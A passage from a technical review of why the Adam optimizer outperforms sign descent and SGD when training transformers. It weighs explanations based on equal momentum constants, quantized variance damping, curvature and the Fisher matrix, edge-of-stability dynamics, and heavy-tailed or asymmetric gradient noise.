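Orvieto and Gower showed that the same formulas follow from variational inference, a method for fitting simple probability distributions to data. At each step, Adam in effect fits the bell curve that makes the newest gradient likely while staying close to the previous bell curve. Balles and Hennig had used a single memory constant in M-SVAG for a related reason. A mean and a mean square give a sensible variance only if both are computed over the same stretch of gradients.

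Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adam Works Better with β₁ = β₂*, offer another argument for equal constants. They call an optimizer gradient scale invariant if multiplying the newest gradient by a positive number leaves the step unchanged. SignSGD has this property exactly, and SGD does not have it at all. To see where Adam stands, suppose a coordinate's gradient grows smoothly by a small fraction δ per step, and let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the memories of $m$ and $v$ in steps. Both averages lag behind the gradient:

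$$m \approx g\,(1-\tau_1\delta), \qquad \sqrt v \approx |g|\,(1-\tau_2\delta), \qquad \frac{m}{\sqrt v} \approx \mathrm{sign}(g)\,\big(1+(\tau_2-\tau_1)\,\delta\big).$$

When the two memories are equal, the lags cancel and only much smaller terms in δ remain. With Adam's original defaults of 0.9 and 0.999, the memories differ by about 990 steps, so a gradient that grows by 0.01% per step makes Adam's steps about 10% longer. With 0.9 and 0.95, the steps are only about 0.1% longer.

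To test this, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues trained six combinations of network and data set with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ each set to 0.9, 0.99 or 0.999, and measured how much the overall length of the update fluctuated. For a given $\beta_1$, setting $\beta_2 = \beta_1$ gave the smoothest updates in every run for four of the combinations and in at least three quarters of the runs for the other two. In a small GPT-style model trained on WikiText with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the fluctuation was 0.63 with $\beta_2 = 0.9$ and 1.15 with $\beta_2 = 0.999$.

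They present this as the reason Adam performs best with equal constants, but smooth updates are not necessarily good ones. SignSGD is perfectly scale invariant and its updates always have the same length, yet it did far worse than Adam in Orvieto and Gower's comparison. The evidence that equal constants are best is also mixed. Orvieto and Gower found them close to the best, while Eschenhagen and colleagues found that the best values of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ tended to rise and fall together but were not always close. Semenov and colleagues' longer runs favoured a much longer memory in $v$. Scale invariance explains why equal constants make Adam behave more simply, but not why Adam beats Signum.

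### The hidden ratio

If damping matters, how precisely must Adam compute it? Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Ratio in Adam*, studied this with equal constants. They rewrote the damping factor in terms of a rescaled relative variance,

$$y = \frac{1-\beta}{\beta}\cdot\frac{v-m^2}{m^2}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\beta}{1-\beta}\,y}} .$$

The rescaling compensates for the length of the memory. A longer memory makes $m$ less noisy and usually smaller, which would raise the ratio without the rescaling.

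They found that $y$ had nearly the same distribution in models of different sizes, early and late in training, and in both initial training and fine-tuning. A simple model explains why. Suppose a coordinate's gradients are pure noise with standard deviation σ and a mean near zero. The average $m$ then has a variance of $\sigma^2(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$, so it equals the square root of this number times a standard bell-curve variable $Z$. The expected value of $v - m^2$ is $2\beta\sigma^2/(1+\beta)$. Inserting both into the definition gives

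$$y \approx \frac{2}{Z^2} .$$

The ratio's distribution doesn't depend on σ or β, so it is the same for coordinates with very different gradient sizes. About half of the ratios are below 4.4, but the distribution has a long tail because $m$ is sometimes close to zero. In a model with 160 million weights and β = 0.9, 46% of the measured ratios were below 4 and 74% were below 20, compared with the formula's predictions of 48% and 75%.

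This result changes what "damping noisy coordinates" means. If noise dominates nearly all coordinates, γ varies mostly because each coordinate's average gradient is sometimes clearly different from zero and sometimes not, rather than because a fixed set of weights is noisy. Adam's step is then roughly $\eta\,m/\sigma$, which is large when the recent gradients agree and small when they happen to cancel. The result doesn't rule out an important minority of steady coordinates, because they would barely show up in a distribution pooled over millions of weights.

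The pattern did not hold early in training with β = 0.999, when 69% of the ratios were below 1 instead of the predicted 16%. The share had fallen to 21% after about ten billion tokens. One explanation for the high early share is that averaging over a thousand steps removes enough noise to reveal a real signal. With the unequal constants 0.9 and 0.999, nearly 4% of the ratios were negative, which cannot happen when the constants are equal.

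Zhou and colleagues then made the ratio less precise. They first replaced every value above 64 with 64, and training hardly changed. They describe such values as rare, but by their own formula about 14% of values exceed 64. The truncation is harmless instead because, with β = 0.95, a ratio of 64 already reduces the step to 3% of the learning rate, so an even shorter step would make little difference.

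Next they rounded $y$ to one of just sixteen levels between 0.25 and 64, which takes four bits to store. An optimizer can keep this rounded ratio in place of $v$, because $y$ has an update rule of its own:

$$y_t = \beta\,x_t^2\,y_{t-1} + (1-x_t)^2, \qquad x_t = \frac{m_{t-1}}{m_t} .$$

The table compares the final validation losses of ordinary Adam with equal constants and the sixteen-level version.

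| Model | β | Adam | Sixteen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million weights | 0.90 | 3.694 | 3.706 |
| 20 million weights | 0.95 | 3.672 | 3.672 |
| 160 million weights | 0.90 | 3.373 | 3.378 |
| 160 million weights | 0.95 | 3.342 | 3.347 |
| 1 billion weights | 0.90 | 2.985 | 2.979 |
| 1 billion weights | 0.95 | 2.982 | 2.973 |

When Zhou and colleagues repeated the smallest model's runs with three random seeds, rounding the ratio raised the average loss by at most 0.015. Dropping the damping raised the loss by about 0.06 in Orvieto and Gower's larger model, though the two set-ups differ. For a model with a billion weights, the rounded ratio would need half a gigabyte, compared with four for $v$ at 32 bits. Zhou and colleagues simulated the rounding in ordinary 32-bit numbers, so they measured its effect on training but not the memory saved.

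### Why sixteen levels work and a constant does not

These results are consistent because the two changes affect the steps differently. A fixed constant did not improve Signum in 2025, while in 2026 a very crude version of the damping worked almost as well as the exact one.

A fixed constant $c$ in Signum's denominator gives steps such as

$$\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{m^2+c}} .$$

This shortens the steps of weights whose average gradient is small in absolute terms, whether or not the gradient is noisy. If √c is 0.001, a weight with an $m$ of 0.1 takes full steps even if its gradients are very noisy, while a weight with a perfectly steady gradient of 0.00001 moves by only 0.01η. The constant also affects some layers much more than others, so no single value suits them all. When Zhou and colleagues trained a small model with β = 0.95 and ε = $10^{-6}$, √v was no larger than ε for about half of the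 embedding weights, but for fewer than 0.4% of the weights in the transformer layers.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a constant $y$ that is the same in every coordinate. That makes γ the same everywhere, so the method is Signum with a lower learning rate. It cannot beat Signum with a well-tuned learning rate, but it helps in choosing that rate. By their formula, the method best matches Adam's average step when $y$ is slightly above 3, which means that Signum's learning rate should be about 0.18 of Adam's at β = 0.90, 0.13 at 0.95 and 0.10 at 0.97. In their experiments, Signum's best learning rate did fall as β rose, and with $y$ set to 3 or 5 the best learning rate stayed close to Adam's.

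With sixteen levels, by contrast, γ can still vary. At β = 0.95, the lowest level gives a step of 0.42η and the highest a step of 0.03η, a fourteenfold range. Between those two levels, rounding changes a step by less than 20%. Setting $y$ to 3.25 everywhere would give all these weights the same step of about 0.13η.

Together, the results suggest that the damping must respond to each coordinate's recent gradients but need not be accurate. They do not show how crude the damping can be before Adam loses its lead over Signum. A version with two or four levels of damping could test this. Balles and colleagues found that shuffling γ did no harm in small image networks, and repeating that experiment on a language model would be another good test.

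### The same question for Muon and Shampoo

Newer optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole raise a parallel question. A matrix stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are its singular values. Muon takes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix, $M = U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$, and sets all the singular values in $\Sigma$ to 1, so the step is $UV^{\mathsf T}$. Signum similarly sets the size of each entry of the averaged gradient to 1 and keeps its sign.

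Shampoo, an older method, relates to Muon much as Adam relates to Signum. It keeps running averages of two products of the gradient matrix $G$ with itself, $L$ for $GG^{\mathsf T}$ and $R$ for $G^{\mathsf T}G$, and takes the step

$$L^{-p}\,M\,R^{-p} .$$

For a matrix with a single entry and $p = 1/4$, this is exactly Adam's $m/\sqrt v$. If the averages have no memory, the same $p$ gives $UV^{\mathsf T}$, just as Adam without memory gives sign descent. Eschenhagen and colleagues showed that a Shampoo step equals a Muon step multiplied by one matrix on the left and another on the right. These two matrices correspond to γ.

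They expected Shampoo to beat Muon for the same reason that Adam beats Signum, and compared all four on language models. The table gives the final perplexities, with $p = 1/2$ for Shampoo. The amount of text is relative to the amount usually recommended for a model of that size.

| Weights | Text | Batch size | Signum | AdamW | Muon | Shampoo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 million | 1× | 64 | 29.19 | 27.09 | 25.89 | 25.20 |
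| 320 million | 1× | 256 | 31.38 | 27.74 | 25.68 | 25.26 |
| 320 million | 8× | 256 | 21.50 | 20.93 | 20.67 | 20.52 |
| 1.5 billion | 1× | 256 | 16.96 | 15.96 | 15.11 | 14.85 |

Shampoo beat Muon in every row, but by much less than AdamW beat Signum. One likely reason is that both matrix methods took the length of each layer's step from Adam, so Muon already had some of Adam's damping. The two comparisons are also less parallel than they appear in the table. The version of Shampoo that reduces exactly to Muon's rule has $p = 1/4$, and it led Muon by only 0.05 to 0.32. It fell slightly behind when both methods used their standard numerical settings.

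Eschenhagen and colleagues also tested whether averaging in the denominator helps only because gradients are noisy. They trained on a small set of photographs in full batch, without momentum, and found that RMSprop reduced the loss faster than sign descent, and Shampoo faster than the matrix version of sign descent. Full-batch gradients have no sampling noise, so the averages must also help in a way that depends on how the gradient changes as the weights move. They may slow a weight down as it approaches its best value, because √v still reflects the larger gradients of earlier steps, whereas sign descent keeps taking steps of the same size and may overshoot.

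The results at different batch sizes in the table also fit poorly with an explanation based only on noise. Larger batches have less noise, so damping should matter less, but Signum's deficit grew from 2.10 at a batch size of 64 to 3.64 at 256. But all runs used the same amount of text, so those at 256 took a quarter as many steps, and the shorter training may have hurt Signum more than Adam.

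## The view that Adam corrects for curvature

An older explanation treats Adam as an approximate second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss (estimated by $v$) as well as its slope, and takes longer steps where curvature is low. The original argument was weak because $v$ averages squared gradients, which are often a poor measure of curvature. Later work supports the view better by showing that curvature differs greatly between parts of a transformer and that an oscillating optimizer's gradients contain information about curvature.

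### Newton's method and the Fisher matrix

Newton's method treats the loss around the current weights as a quadratic and jumps to the quadratic's minimum. Its step is $-H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. For a model with a billion weights, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, far too many to store. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes methods such as AdamW as crude approximations of curvature or scale, since they keep one number per coordinate and ignore how coordinates interact.

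Kingma and Ba linked Adam to curvature through the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's predicted probabilities change when its weights change. They described $\hat v$ as approximating the diagonal of this matrix. Natural gradient descent multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the full matrix, whereas Adam divides by the square root of $\hat v$, which they called a "more conservative" adaptation.

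A model with one weight shows why squared gradients might measure curvature. Suppose it predicts the label 1 with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-w})$ and the label 0 otherwise. The gradient of its loss is $p-1$ when the label is 1 and $p$ when the label is 0. If the labels follow the model's own predictions, the average squared gradient is

$$p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p\,(1-p),$$

which is exactly the second derivative of the loss. In larger models, the Fisher matrix usually equals only part of the Hessian, the part that ignores the curvature of the network's own outputs.

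### Where a sign step imitates a Newton step

The toy loss $50a^2 + \tfrac12 b^2$ has curvature 100 along $a$ and 1 along $b$. The table shows how far each method moves the two weights towards zero in one step.

| Start $(a, b)$ | Gradient descent, learning rate 0.01 | Newton's method | Sign descent, steps of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\ 1)$ | $(1,\ 0.01)$ | $(1,\ 1)$ | $(0.01,\ 0.01)$ |
| $(0.01,\ 1)$ | $(0.01,\ 0.01)$ | $(0.01,\ 1)$ | $(0.01,\ 0.01)$ |
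| $(1,\ 0.01)$ | $(1,\ 0.0001)$ | $(1,\ 0.01)$ | $(0.01,\ 0.01)$ |

From the first starting point, sign descent moves in Newton's direction, though more slowly. From the second, it takes the same step as gradient descent. This happens because each gradient entry is the curvature times the distance from the best value. Newton's method divides by the curvature, which leaves the distance, while sign descent divides by the size of the whole entry, which removes the distance too. Sign descent therefore corrects for curvature only when all weights are about equally far from their best values.

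Newton's steps also shrink as the weights approach the minimum, whereas sign descent's fixed steps overshoot it. *On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers*, Yushun Zhang's doctoral thesis, cites proofs that Adam can also cycle around the minimum of a quadratic without reaching it when the learning rate is constant and $\beta_2 < 1$.

### Why squared gradients are a poor substitute

If $v$ estimates curvature, Adam should divide by $v$, not by $\sqrt v$. Suppose $v$ equals the two curvatures, 100 and 1. At $a = b = 1$ the gradients are also 100 and 1, and dividing them by $\sqrt v$ gives steps in the ratio 10 to 1, where Newton's method would move both weights equally. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *An Improved Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, call the link to natural gradient descent questionable for this reason. They were discussing methods based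 on AdaGrad, a predecessor of Adam that also divides by a square root. (Gradient noise may justify the square root in a different way.)

A second objection is that the Fisher matrix uses labels drawn from the model's predictions, while Adam's gradients use the real labels in the training data. The version with real labels is called the empirical Fisher. In the one-weight model, suppose half of the real labels are 1 but the model gives label 1 a probability of only 0.01. The curvature is then about 0.01 and the average squared gradient is about 0.49, roughly 50 times as large. If the model gives the correct probability of 0.5, both are 0.25.

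In *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) argue that the conditions for such agreement are unlikely to hold in practice. The usual argument requires a model that fits the data well and is already close to a minimum, when little optimization remains. In a simple linear regression, they found that dividing by the empirical Fisher distorted the gradient so much that the updates were worse than those of gradient descent. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical Fisher as considerably less useful than the true Fisher for measuring curvature.

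Adam also squares the average gradient of a batch, not the gradient of each example. When the one-weight model correctly predicts 50%, the full-batch gradient is zero, so $v$ falls to zero even though the curvature is 0.25. With batches of 100 random examples, the squared batch gradient averages 0.0025, which is still proportional to the curvature, but only because of sampling noise. The Fisher argument therefore can't explain why Adam still outperforms gradient descent in full-batch training.

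Moreover, true curvature isn't always the best scale. *Adam or Gauss-Newton?* (Liu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared Adam's scaling with scaling by the Gauss–Newton matrix, a standard approximation of the Hessian. Gauss–Newton scaling is optimal for linear regression in a well-chosen coordinate system, but they proved that this no longer holds in a poorly chosen one, or for a non-convex form of logistic regression. Adam's scaling had advantages in these cases, and experiments on artificial problems and CIFAR-10 supported the theory.

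### Measuring the distance from natural gradient descent

Paka-Hegde (2026), in *How Far is Adam from Natural Gradient Descent?*, measured how much Adam's updates differ from natural gradient steps. The measure, which Wu and colleagues designed, is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\Delta^{\mathsf T} F\, \Delta}}{|\Delta^{\mathsf T} g|}$$

for an update $\Delta$, a gradient $g$ and the Fisher matrix $F$. It compares how much the update changes the model's predictions with how much it should change the loss. A lower score means better alignment, and the length of the update doesn't matter.

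The study used four small problems: two linear regressions, a logistic regression with 200 examples, and a network with 692 weights. In the second linear regression, the highest curvature was about 27,000 times the lowest.

| Problem | Adam's score at step 1 | Adam's final score | Steps for natural gradient descent to converge | Steps for Adam to converge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, even curvature | 0.2 | 1,000 | 18 | 600 |
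| Linear regression, uneven curvature | 0.08 | 100 | 44 | 1,000 |
| Logistic regression | 1.5 | 6 | 17 | over 2,000 |
| Small neural network | 3 | 1,000 | over 500 | under 500 |

In the neural network, Adam reached the lowest training loss despite its high score. Paka-Hegde concluded that a variant of sign descent may be a more accurate model of Adam than natural gradient descent is.

The high scores are weaker evidence than they appear. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, no update can score below

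$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{g^{\mathsf T} F^{-1} g}},$$

and a natural gradient step scores exactly this much. The minimum score rises without limit as the gradient shrinks, so every optimizer's score rises as it converges. In the first problem, $F$ is close to the identity matrix, so even a perfectly aligned step would score about 1,000 once the gradient's length fell to 0.001. SGD's score rose there too, although its steps are nearly natural gradient steps. Dividing each score by the minimum at that point would give a fairer measure.

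Paka-Hegde also never ran sign descent, so it can't show that sign descent models Adam better. The argument links sign-like behaviour to values of $\beta_2$ near 1, but Adam reduces exactly to sign descent only when $\beta_2 = 0$. A slowly changing $v$ evens out typical step sizes, but the updates still depend on more than the gradients' signs.

The step counts are more informative. Natural gradient descent solved all three regressions in fewer than 50 steps, so Adam clearly lacks much of natural gradient descent's curvature correction. The exact ratios between step counts mean little, because Paka-Hegde chose the learning rates for stability rather than speed. The problems are small enough to compute the exact Fisher matrix, but none involves a transformer or text, where Adam's lead over SGD is largest. The results show that Adam can differ greatly from natural gradient descent and still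 train well, but not which simpler method best describes Adam in a language model.

### Curvature differs between parts of a transformer

Adam could still benefit from adjusting to curvature only roughly. The best evidence comes from *Why Transformers Need Adam* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which estimated Hessian spectra, the distributions of curvatures along a Hessian's principal directions. Whole-network spectra looked similar for transformers and convolutional networks, so they could not explain why SGD does badly only on transformers.

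The difference appeared when they examined blocks of weights separately, such as the embeddings or the query weights of one layer. In convolutional networks, the blocks had similar spectra. In transformers, the spectra differed greatly, which Zhang and colleagues call block heterogeneity. They summarized it as the average Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ, over all pairs of blocks before training. (The standard form of this distance never exceeds 1, so the scores must use another scale, and only their relative sizes are meaningful.)

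| Model | Average distance between blocks | SGD compared with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | about 0.1 | Similar |
| GPT-2, already trained | 19 | Slower, but reached a similar loss |
| MLP-Mixer, an image network without attention | 35 | Worse |
| BERT | 53 | Much worse |
| GPT-2, from scratch | 83 | Much worse |
| ViT-base, an image transformer | 286 | Much worse |

Results on MLP-Mixer suggest that attention is not necessary for the effect. Zhang and colleagues also rescaled the layers of a simple four-layer network to make its blocks differ more, and SGD fell further behind Adam as the differences grew.

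The result for ViT-base is harder to accept. ViT-base has by far the highest block heterogeneity score, but when Zhang, Islamov and colleagues tuned both optimizers on an image transformer in 2026, SGD reached a lower loss than Adam. The teams used different set-ups, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they do suggest that block heterogeneity alone doesn't predict how far SGD will fall behind Adam.

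An experiment on quadratic losses gives clearer evidence of cause and effect. Zhang and colleagues placed the same nine curvatures into three blocks in two ways:

| Arrangement | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different blocks | 1, 2, 3 | 99, 100, 101 | 4998, 4999, 5000 | Gradient descent far behind Adam |
| Similar blocks | 1, 99, 4998 | 2, 100, 4999 | 3, 101, 5000 | Gradient descent level with Adam |

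In the first arrangement, each block would do well with its own learning rate, but gradient descent must use one rate for all three. In the second, every block contains both steep and flat directions, so separate rates for the blocks would not help. The curvatures are the same in both cases, so only their arrangement can explain the different results.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound for a version of Adam without momentum, in which $\beta_2 = 1$ keeps $v$ at the square of the first gradient $g_0$. Each coordinate then moves by $\eta\,g_t/|g_0|$. The first step is a sign step, but later steps shrink with the gradient, which avoids the overshooting. If each coordinate's curvature is independent of the others, the curvature cancels from this ratio, leaving only the current and initial distances. The method therefore works well when the initial distances are similar.

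The bound depends on condition numbers, which are ratios of the highest curvature to the lowest. Gradient descent needs a number of steps proportional to the condition number of the whole problem, which is 5,000 here. Adam's bound is proportional to the largest condition number of any block, multiplied by a factor $r$ that depends on the starting point. In simulations, $r$ was at most 1,000 in at least two thirds of the trials. Zhang and colleagues took the blocks' condition numbers to be about 1 and concluded that Adam could be five times as fast. But the block with curvatures 1, 2 and 3 has a condition number of 3, which reduces the predicted advantage to 1.7 times and makes the bound weaker evidence than the experiment.

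On average, Adam's scaling made the blocks' condition numbers 7 to 19 times worse, so its advantage came from balancing the blocks against each other.

Yushun Zhang's thesis attributes the Hessian's block structure to matrix multiplication, in which each output depends on only one row of the weight matrix. In a small transformer, most of the Hessian's large entries link weights that feed the same output neuron or, for query and key weights, the same attention head. Links between layers are present at the start of training but weaken as the loss approaches its minimum.

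This structure suits Adam, which can rescale individual coordinates but not mixtures of them. On random quadratics whose Hessians link all the coordinates, Adam did worse than gradient descent, and its scaling became more effective as the Hessians came closer to diagonal. The thesis does not settle why Adam has no advantage on convolutional networks. The blocks in their Hessians may be too similar, but Zhang has not checked whether these Hessians have the same block structure.

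### How oscillation reveals curvature

None of this explains how $v$ could follow curvature when Adam computes only gradients. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) explains this for full-batch RMSprop, where $v$ gets information about curvature from the overshooting that looks like a flaw in sign descent.

Take a single weight with curvature $h$ that jumps back and forth between $x$ and $-x$. Its gradient always has size $hx$, so $\sqrt v = hx$ and RMSprop's step has length $\eta$. The weight travels $2x$ per step, so $x = \eta/2$, and the learning rate that RMSprop in effect applies to the gradient is

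$$\frac{\eta}{\sqrt v} = \frac{\eta}{h\,\eta/2} = \frac{2}{h} .$$

This is the largest learning rate at which gradient descent remains stable. With curvatures of 100 and 1, the effective rates are 0.02 and 2, the same hundredfold ratio as in Newton's method. The square root is now correct, because $\sqrt v$, not $v$, is proportional to the curvature.

The balance corrects itself. If the effective rate rises above $2/h$, the oscillations grow, and the larger gradients increase $v$, which shortens the steps. If the rate falls below $2/h$, the oscillations die down, $v$ shrinks and the steps lengthen. Researchers call this regime the edge of stability.

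To describe whole networks, Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow, a smooth path that follows the optimizer's average position and leaves out the oscillations. Along this path, $v$ often settles at a value that depends only on the current weights. If $p_i = \sqrt{v_i}/\eta$ is the inverse of coordinate $i$'s effective learning rate, the settled values minimize

$$\sum_i p_i + \frac{1}{\eta^2}\sum_i \frac{g_i^2}{p_i}$$

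among all values that keep training stable. The first sum favours high learning rates. The second favours lower ones and slows training, but it matters less as $\eta$ grows.

When the curvature of each coordinate is independent of the others, stability requires $p_i \ge h_i/2$, and the solution is

$$\sqrt{v_i} = \max\!\big(|g_i|,\ \eta\,h_i/2\big).$$

A coordinate with a large gradient therefore takes a sign step, while one within $\eta/2$ of its best value takes a step given by its gradient scaled by curvature. In this simple case, the sign-descent and curvature views describe the same optimizer at different distances from the minimum.

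Cohen and colleagues tested their flows on six small architectures, including a transformer, using a subset of CIFAR-10 and an artificial sorting task. The flows predicted the long-term path of training accurately in many settings, but less accurately at high learning rates. At most points, but not all, the scaling that RMSprop settles into would reduce the loss faster than gradient descent at its largest stable learning rate.

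Besides adjusting to curvature, RMSprop benefited from its oscillations, which pushed the weights towards regions of lower curvature, where longer steps are stable. When Cohen and colleagues removed this effect from the flow, it moved into regions of higher curvature and eventually made slower progress.

Later work has extended the analysis to momentum. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) derives a central flow for Adam. The limit on curvature, relative to Adam's scaling, is $2(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$ divided by the learning rate. This is 38 divided by the learning rate when $\beta_1 = 0.9$, compared with 2 divided by the learning rate without momentum. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that full-batch Adam regulates the curvature along the direction of its movement, which is not necessarily the direction of highest curvature. The networks tested included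 GPT-2 medium, which is much larger than the models in the original experiments.

This regulation keeps training stable, but it does not equalize curvature. *Loss Landscape Features That Make Adam Stall* (2026) measured condition numbers of $10^5$ to $10^6$ after Adam's rescaling, though only on problems where Adam made little progress.

The central-flow analysis can't explain why Adam's lead is larger on text than on images, because it treats the loss as a black box. Cohen and colleagues also expect it to fail as $\beta_2$ approaches zero, the sign-descent limit, because $v$ then changes too quickly. The analysis applies only to full-batch training, and they warn that adaptive optimizers could behave very differently on small batches. With small batches, sampling noise also adds to $v$, so a large $v$ may reflect a noisy gradient rather than a steep loss.

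## Does gradient noise explain the gap, and when does the sign fail?

In experiments, Adam's lead over SGD grew as gradient noise fell, and SGD nearly caught up when batches were very small and noisy. This conflicts with an influential earlier hypothesis that Adam does better on text because it handles very large gradient errors better. Noise is a bigger problem for the plain sign rule, which can move a weight the wrong way if most batches give a small gradient in one direction and a few give a large gradient in the other.

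### The heavy-tail hypothesis

In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019) compared BERT, a language transformer on which Adam beats SGD, with ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs, where SGD did better. They kept each network at its initial weights and measured how far each batch gradient was from the full gradient. These errors stayed close to their average size for ResNet-50, but some of BERT's were far larger than average.

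Statisticians call such noise heavy-tailed. In the strict sense that Zhang and colleagues used, its variance is infinite, so an estimate of the variance never settles down, however many samples it uses. The estimate for ResNet-50 settled, but the one for BERT had not done so at nearly ten million samples. (A finite training set cannot have infinite variance, but they argued that a variance too large to be useful causes the same problems.)

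A one-weight example shows the danger for SGD. If the loss is $\tfrac12 x^2$ and the noise is $\xi$, each step replaces $x$ with

$$x - \eta\,(x+\xi) = (1-\eta)\,x - \eta\,\xi .$$

The average of $x^2$ is then at least $\eta^2$ times the average of $\xi^2$. If the average of $\xi^2$ is infinite, no fixed learning rate reduces the expected squared gradient. Zhang and colleagues proved that suitable clipping makes SGD converge under heavy-tailed noise, and that no algorithm has a better worst-case rate, apart from constant factors.

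Both the architecture and the data contribute to the heavy tails. A network with attention had heavy-tailed gradient noise even when random Gaussian inputs replaced the text. Without attention, the noise was heavy-tailed on Wikipedia text but not on random inputs.

Their training results fit the hypothesis less well. Capping the overall gradient length improved SGD but left it far behind Adam on BERT and on a six-layer Transformer-XL. Capping each coordinate separately brought SGD close to Adam on the Transformer-XL. Their optimizer, ACClip, which also adjusts each cap during training, beat Adam on BERT models of three sizes. With 12 layers, its validation loss was 1.615, compared with 1.718 for Adam.

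But capping each coordinate also makes update sizes more equal, in addition to removing outliers. If two weights have gradients of 10 and 0.1 and both are capped at 0.1, they take equal steps. If every gradient exceeds the same cap in magnitude, the method is sign descent. The success of coordinate-wise clipping is therefore also evidence that equalizing update sizes helps.

Zhang and colleagues suggested that RMSprop itself is a form of clipping. Its denominator includes the newest gradient, which limits the step when that gradient is unusually large. Leaving out ε, we can write the step as

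$$\eta\,\frac{g_t}{\sqrt{\beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2}} .$$

The second term under the root dominates once $|g_t|$ exceeds $\sqrt{\beta_2/(1-\beta_2)}$ times its usual size, and the step then levels off at $\eta/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$. This threshold is about 3 times the usual size with RMSprop's original $\beta_2$ of 0.9, but about 32 times with Adam's original default of 0.999. A denominator that averages over so many steps does little to limit the steps caused by moderate outliers.

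Kunstner and colleagues later found that Adam's lead on language tasks was as large or larger in full-batch training, where there is no sampling noise, so heavy-tailed noise cannot be its main cause. Srećković and colleagues also found that, in language model training, SGD did equally well with or without clipping at small batch sizes, but diverged without it at large ones. If noisy outliers were SGD's main problem, clipping should have mattered most at small batch sizes, where gradients are noisiest.

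### When the sign points the wrong way

Sign descent has a different problem with noise. In the example from Hinton's lecture, the gradients cancel, so the weight should stay put, but the sign rule makes it drift. With a slightly different pattern of gradients, the sign rule moves the weight in the wrong direction.

Suppose a weight's gradient on a single training example is +10 with probability 0.2 and −1 otherwise. The average gradient is

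$$0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = +1.2 ,$$

so the weight should go down. But four examples in five have a negative gradient, so the average sign is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. With a batch size of 1, sign descent raises the weight by 0.6η per step on average. A lower learning rate only slows the movement in the wrong direction.

Larger batches correct the error because they average the gradients before the optimizer takes the sign. In a batch of 16, two examples with a gradient of +10 are enough to outweigh fourteen with −1. A batch contains at least two +10 examples 86% of the time, which makes the average sign about +0.7.

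| Batch size | Chance that the sign is right | Average sign | Average sign if the noise followed a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −0.60 | +0.21 |
| 4 | 59% | +0.18 | +0.41 |
| 16 | 86% | +0.72 | +0.72 |
| 64 | 99% | +0.99 | +0.97 |

The last column comes from the earlier formula for bell-shaped noise, adapted to batches. If μ is the average gradient and σ the standard deviation for one example, a batch of $B$ examples has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt B$, and the average sign is

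$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sign}(g)] = 2\,P(g>0) - 1 = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{B}{2}}\;\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, μ is 1.2 and σ is 4.4. The formula assumes that the noise follows a bell curve, which is symmetric, so it always predicts that the sign will be right more than half the time. That prediction is wrong at batch size 1, where the sign is usually wrong. By batch size 16, averaging has made the noise symmetric enough for the formula to work well.

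RMSprop moves in the right direction on average even at batch size 1. The average squared gradient is $0.2 \times 100 + 0.8 \times 1 = 20.8$, so with a long memory $\sqrt v$ stays near 4.56. The rare gradient then produces a step of 2.19η down, and the common one produces a step of 0.22η up, for an average of 0.26η down. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ the denominator varies more, but the average step is still about 0.22η in the right direction.

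Momentum can also help if it is applied before taking the sign. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the average $m$ varies about as much as the gradient of a batch 19 times as large. Signum, which takes the sign of $m$, therefore usually moves the weight in the right direction in this example, while averaging the signs of individual gradients does not.

Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, gave simple convex problems on which signSGD never reaches the minimum. It fails because the sign is biased, meaning that the average of the signs need not point in the same direction as the average gradient. They proposed error feedback, which adds the difference between the intended step and the sign step to the next step, and proved that this restores SGD's rate of convergence.

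Heavy tails alone do not cause this failure. If the noise is symmetric and has a single peak, the sign is right more than half the time, however large the outliers are. Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues (2025), in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise*, proved that sign methods can handle even asymmetric heavy-tailed noise if they first average enough gradients. With large enough batches, signSGD converges with high probability and has no clipping threshold to tune. Momentum can replace the larger batches, although they proved this only for the average over many runs.

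Noise with heavier tails requires more averaging. Suppose the magnitude of the noise, raised to the power κ, has a finite average, where κ is more than 1 and at most 2. A smaller κ allows heavier tails. To halve the target size of the gradient, the theory requires 16 times as many training examples in total if κ is 2, and 32 times as many if κ is 1.5. When κ is 1.5, each batch must also be eight times as large.

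Kornilov and colleagues also studied majority voting, in which each of many workers sends only the sign of its own gradient and the optimizer follows the majority. With symmetric, single-peaked noise, this brings the factor back to 16 for every κ. But voting makes a wrong direction more likely when each worker's sign is more often wrong than right. In the example above, a vote among 16 workers with one example each would give the wrong direction more than 99% of the time, while the sign of their averaged gradient is right 86% of the time.

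### Small batches and many steps

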